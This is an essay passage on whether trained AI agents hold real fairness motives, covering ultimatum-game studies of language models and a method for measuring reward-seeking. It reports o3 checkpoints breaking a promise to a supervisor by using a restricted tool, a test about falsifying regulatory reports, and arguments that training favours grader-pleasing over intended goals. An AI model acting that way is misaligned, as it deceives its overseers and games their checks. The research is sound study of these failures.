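A player gains by being kind when the partner's kindness is positive and unkind when it is negative. The kindness terms stay small however much money is at stake, so a player becomes less willing to pay for revenge as the sums grow.

Rabin designed his measure for players who choose at the same time, but it can be applied roughly to Falk's games if we assume that the responder would accept either offer. Choosing 8/2 over an even split then scores (2 − 3.5)/3, or −0.5. Choosing it over keeping everything scores +0.5, and having no alternative scores 0. These scores correctly rank three of the games by how often people refused the 8/2 offer. However, choosing 8/2 over 2/8 also scores −0.5, and people refused 8/2 much less often in that game than when the alternative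 was an even split. They may have sympathized with a proposer whose only way to be generous was to take the small share.

A designer could build a kindness term like Rabin's into an agent's reward. To use it, the agent would have to work out which options its partner had and what the partner expected it to do, which is much harder than reading two payoffs.

The anticipating agent can handle Falk's games as a proposer without such a term, because it can learn a separate acceptance rate for each game. When the alternative is an even split, keeping 8 earns it 4.4 points on average, so it splits evenly and gets 5. When the alternative is to offer 8, keeping 8 earns it 5.9 points on average, so it keeps 8. Its choices closely follow people's judgments about intentions. On this point it models what people consider fair better than the other agent does, although fairness is not part of its reward.

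### A crude motive may still be a motive

Someone defending the inequity-averse design can reply that human motives are often crude too. A father who always cuts the cake into equal slices without asking who is hungry is still trying to be fair. The guilt penalty sometimes outweighs the agent's own payoff, even when nobody could object, as it did in the button games of Hughes and colleagues. The formula ignores intentions, effort and ownership, so an agent that follows it understands fairness poorly, but it could still have a real motive to be fair.

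This reply is convincing for an agent that calculates the formula before each choice, but less so for one that was only trained on a reward containing the formula, because training can produce the right behavior for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

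The guilty agents in the button games may have learned something just as narrow. A rule such as "eat for a while, then press the button" would have kept their penalties low in those rooms without their tracking who was ahead. An experimenter could check by changing the button so that it took apples from the poorer agent. An agent averse to being ahead would learn not to press it, and should stop immediately if it understood what the button did.

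Conversely, an agent trained only on its own payoff may pick up fair habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a very simple simulated agent. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but quality was correlated with another trait. That trait spread during training when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if no action had it at the start.

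Generosity in the ultimatum game could be a trait of this kind, since better offers are more likely to be accepted. After thousands of bargains with people who refuse low offers, an agent might be generous out of habit and stay generous for a while after people could no longer refuse. Further training on a selfish reward would remove the habit, because generosity would now reduce the agent's earnings. We therefore can't tell what a trained agent pursues just from the reward its designers wrote.

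### Why matching human data does not identify a motive

Comparing an agent's offers with people's offers is also not enough to determine whether the agent shares their fairness motives. An offer depends on both what the agent believes and what it wants, so a difference in beliefs can exactly offset a difference in motives and produce the same offers.

Take an agent with guilt weight β that is dividing $10 and believes the acceptance curve is p(s). Then imagine a selfish agent that believes in a different curve,

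q(s) = p(s) × [1 − β(10 − 2s)/(10 − s)]

for offers up to half. The selfish agent's expected payoff is q(s) × (10 − s), which works out as

p(s) × [(10 − s) − β(10 − 2s)]

This equals the inequity-averse agent's expected reward. The two agents value every such offer equally, so no one could use their offers in this game to tell them apart, however many were recorded. Like any ordinary acceptance curve, the selfish agent's belief q(s) stays between 0 and 1 and rises with the offer.

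On the invented curve used throughout, people accept an offer of $3 about 73 percent of the time and $4 about 95 percent of the time. An agent that knows these rates and has a guilt weight of 0.6 makes the same choices as a selfish agent that believes the rates are 48 and 76 percent. An observer who saw only the offers could describe either agent as fair-minded or as expecting more refusals than there are.

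Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to reproduce human play with simulated agents. They collected 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier ultimatum experiments and built agents with different motives:

- Selfish learners repeated whatever had earned them the most money, and could learn to refuse low offers if that led to better ones.
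- Value-based agents weighed wealth against fairness, where fairness meant closeness to an even split.
- Norm-following agents did what they thought the other side expected, judging by earlier offers and refusals.

The table compares the agents' settled behavior with people's behavior in the first round. A demand is the amount out of 1,000 that the proposer wants to keep.

| | Average demand | Acceptance rate |
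|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Selfish learners | 551 | 60% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 82% |
| Norm-following agents, random start | 494 | 50% |

The average demands of the selfish learners and the value-based agents were both within the margin of error for the human average. The norm-followers demanded too little when they started at random, but reached the human level from some other starting points. We therefore can't choose between the three explanations from average demands alone.

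The models differed in their acceptance rates. The selfish proposers moderated their demands only because responders kept refusing, so 40 percent of their offers failed. People made equally moderate demands but were refused far less often. The norm-followers' acceptance rate settled at either 50 or 100 percent and never came near the human rate.

The results don't show that people weigh wealth against fairness. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of the value-based model's two settings and kept the one that came closest to two human averages. A model that can be adjusted this much should match two numbers. They also tested only one version of the selfish learner, and other learning rules might have done better.

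The value-based agents also failed to match how people's play changes over ten rounds. People's demands rise slightly, whereas these agents never change. The norm-following agents reproduced the rise in demands but not the changes in acceptance. A mixture of the two types came closest to human play over the ten rounds, but no mixture matched it completely.

Fitted fairness weights have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues estimated a guilt weight of 0.61 for GPT-4o from its choices by assuming that it was maximizing a particular formula, and a good fit would not prove that assumption.

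### Six language models and the reasons they gave

Researchers can at least ask a language model for its reasons. Araujo and Uhlig required one with every offer in their ultimatum experiment. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. They repeated each combination 50 times, starting the model afresh for every run. Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so they are a poor guide to today's strongest systems.

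The last two columns of the table show the change in the offer in percentage points, adjusted for the size of the sum. Changes of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept | Other player is a person | Model advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | −23.6 | −1.1 |
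| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −1.8 | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | +6.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | +12.9 | −5.3 |

The averages combine very different offers. With $10 to divide, the larger Llama model gave away around 90 percent when it played for itself but recommended giving only about 20 percent when it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that DeepSeek, playing for itself, offered a person half at every stake, but offered another AI 54 percent of $10 and only about 6 percent of $10,000. Four of the models became less generous as the stake grew, Gemma became more generous, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

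A fixed guilt weight alone would not produce these swings. Multiplying the sum by 1,000 multiplies every term in the Fehr–Schmidt formula by 1,000, which leaves the preferred share unchanged. The formula also has no term for who the other player is.

An anticipating agent could change its offers in this way if it expected some players to refuse more often than others. But the models' predictions are not very consistent. DeepSeek advised a person to offer another AI about 10 percent. When it was the AI receiving an offer from a person, its minimum was 27 percent of $10 and about 13 percent of $10,000, so an opponent with the same minimums would have refused all of its recommended offers.

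Araujo and Uhlig made this comparison for every model, using the model's own minimum as the best guess of what another AI would accept and 25 percent as the minimum for a person. They found that none of the models maximized the proposer's expected payoff. When each model played for itself against another AI, GPT-5 mini gave up 7.6 percent of what it could have earned, and the larger Llama model gave up 96 percent.

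The reasons the models wrote sound much like the shopkeeper's. They often mentioned fairness, but usually as a way to make acceptance more likely. Many models' responses still mentioned fairness even when a different sum or opponent had moved their offers away from an equal split. Some of the reasoning was wrong. Several responses called the game zero-sum, although a refusal costs both players. Others appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, but this game had only one round.

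The very generous offers also came with explanations that mentioned the risk of refusal. Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to be as sure as possible of getting something. The stated aim is self-interested, but the offer serves it badly, because a selfish player should give away $9 only if it expects the AI to refuse an even split at least four times in five.

Araujo and Uhlig write in the abstract of a later revision that these altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk." That conclusion is stronger than the written reasons can support. In the earlier version, they warn that a stated reason is useful evidence of how a model frames and justifies an offer, but doesn't reliably show that coherent optimization produced the offer.

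The models had to write the reason before the numbers, so the reason could have influenced the offer, or it could have been a plausible introduction to an offer the model would have made anyway. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from training on human feedback, which rewards models for being polite and helpful. A model could learn to give generously from that training and learn to write about refusal from the many economics texts that discuss this game.

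### Changing what an agent believes will be rewarded

An experimenter can avoid both problems by changing what an agent believes and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. An experimenter could easily expose Kant's shopkeeper this way, by convincing him that no customer will ever find out what he charges the child and then observing the price.

Højmark and colleagues did something similar to language models, though they tested honesty rather than fairness. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its work during training or testing. They trained the model further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that presented a claim about what the grader rewards as true. If they had only told the model this claim, it might have disbelieved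 it or realized that it was in a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' summary of the work, explains why changing one belief is not enough. Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers a certain coding style, and the model starts to write in that style. The model may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like the style, or it may just use the style more after reading about it so often.

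The researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies are affected by reading about honesty and task completion, so the difference between them shows how much weight the model gives to the grader relative to the developer.

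In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

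| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise almost every time when it believed honesty was rewarded, and almost never when it believed finishing the task was rewarded. This is how the shopkeeper would behave. The model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that reasoning, because the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect on the model's behavior.

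The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before this extra training as it did after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty had a larger effect and made the checkpoint honest. In the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the discussion of honesty had made honesty more salient, which is another reason to compare the two trained copies with each other rather than comparing one with the original.

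The late checkpoint also depended more on its beliefs about the grader in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

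Reinforcement learning may not have this effect on every model. For a training course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The o3 results therefore show what this kind of training can do, but researchers would have to test any other agent separately.

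### How the test could be adapted to fairness

Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other dispositions. They did not apply it to bargaining, so a fairness version is only a proposal.

Researchers could make two copies of an agent that shares equally. They would train one on invented documents saying that people accept almost any offer from an AI, and the other on documents saying that people refuse anything below half. Each copy would then divide $10 with someone. If the agent shares only because it anticipates refusal, the first copy would offer next to nothing and the second would offer $5. If the agent has a guilt weight of 0.6, both copies would offer $5. The test would separate the effects of motives and beliefs because the researchers control what each copy is taught about refusals. They would still need to ask each copy how often people refuse,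 to check that it believed the documents.

A drop in the offer would not prove that the agent lacks a fairness motive, because an agent with a guilt weight of 0.45 would also lower its offer from $5 to nothing.

A second pair of copies would learn different things about the grader from two sets of documents. In one set, graders would reward an AI for keeping as much as it can, while the people it deals with want equal shares. In the other, graders would reward equal shares, while the people it works for want profit.

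This comparison matters most for an agent trained with a guilt penalty. That agent lost reward in training whenever it got ahead of someone. It may have become averse to being ahead, or it may have learned that graders deduct points for being ahead. In the second case, it shares only to avoid losing points. It would still pass the dictator game by sharing with a person who couldn't refuse, but it would stop sharing once it believed that graders no longer minded.

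The table gives the predicted behavior of agents that all share equally at first, each for a different reason.

| Why the agent shares | If it believes people accept any offer | If it believes graders reward keeping more |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid refusals | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing |
| To please graders that penalize inequality | Keeps sharing | Stops sharing |
| Aversion to being ahead, guilt weight 0.6 | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing |
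| A habit of halving every sum | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing |

The last two agents behave identically in both comparisons, because a habit doesn't depend on beliefs. An experimenter would need another test to tell them apart, such as multiplying each dollar given by four, which would change the inequity-averse agent's gift but not the habitual agent's.

None of this would test whether an agent understands fairness. To do so, experimenters could change facts that ought to affect a fair division, such as who did the work or what else a proposer could have offered, and facts that ought not to, such as the name of the currency. An agent that understands fairness well would respond to who did the work and ignore the currency's name. People disagree about whether some of these facts should matter, though, so the experiment would partly measure whether the agent agrees with the experimenters.

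Such experiments would also need a trial run on agents with known motives, like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on their three versions of an open model. Small agents built with different guilt weights would suit this well. A test that could not distinguish a weight of 0.6 from a weight of 0 would be of little use on a large language model.

### What varied training favors

Designers might hope to produce a real fairness motive by training an agent in situations so varied that no narrow habit can succeed in all of them. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They argue that developers need to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits before they can address the cause.

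An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes an agent more likely to seek reward. The agent can approach each task either by thinking about what will earn reward or by using a skill specific to that task. The approach that earns more becomes more common, and each approach improves with practice. In a single environment, the task-specific skill can dominate because it improves quickly. But practice at thinking about reward in one environment also helps in the others, so this approach improves faster as environments are added. With enough environments, it can become dominant even if the agent rarely thinks about reward at first.

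This result depends on the assumptions that thinking about reward gives the agent some advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as specific skills do. The post cautions against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing the idea on small language models.

Suppose designers train an agent to split money, share chores and set prices, and penalize inequality every time. Always offering half would fail in most of these tasks, so training on all of them would tend to remove that habit. But keeping everyone's payoffs close together would work in every task, and so would doing whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader measures inequality correctly, these two strategies earn the same reward, so adding more kinds of task would not favor either. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that a model that seeks the grader's approval can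 score as well as one that does what its developers intend.

When the grader makes mistakes, an agent that seeks approval scores higher than one that seeks equal outcomes. Suppose the agent has $10 to divide and knows that the other person has already earned $4, but the grader doesn't. An agent that seeks equal outcomes gives her $3, which leaves both of them with $7. The grader sees a split of $7 and $3 and penalizes the agent for being $4 ahead. An agent that seeks approval gives her $5 and receives no penalty. If this happens often, training will gradually replace the agent that seeks equal outcomes with one that seeks the grader's approval.
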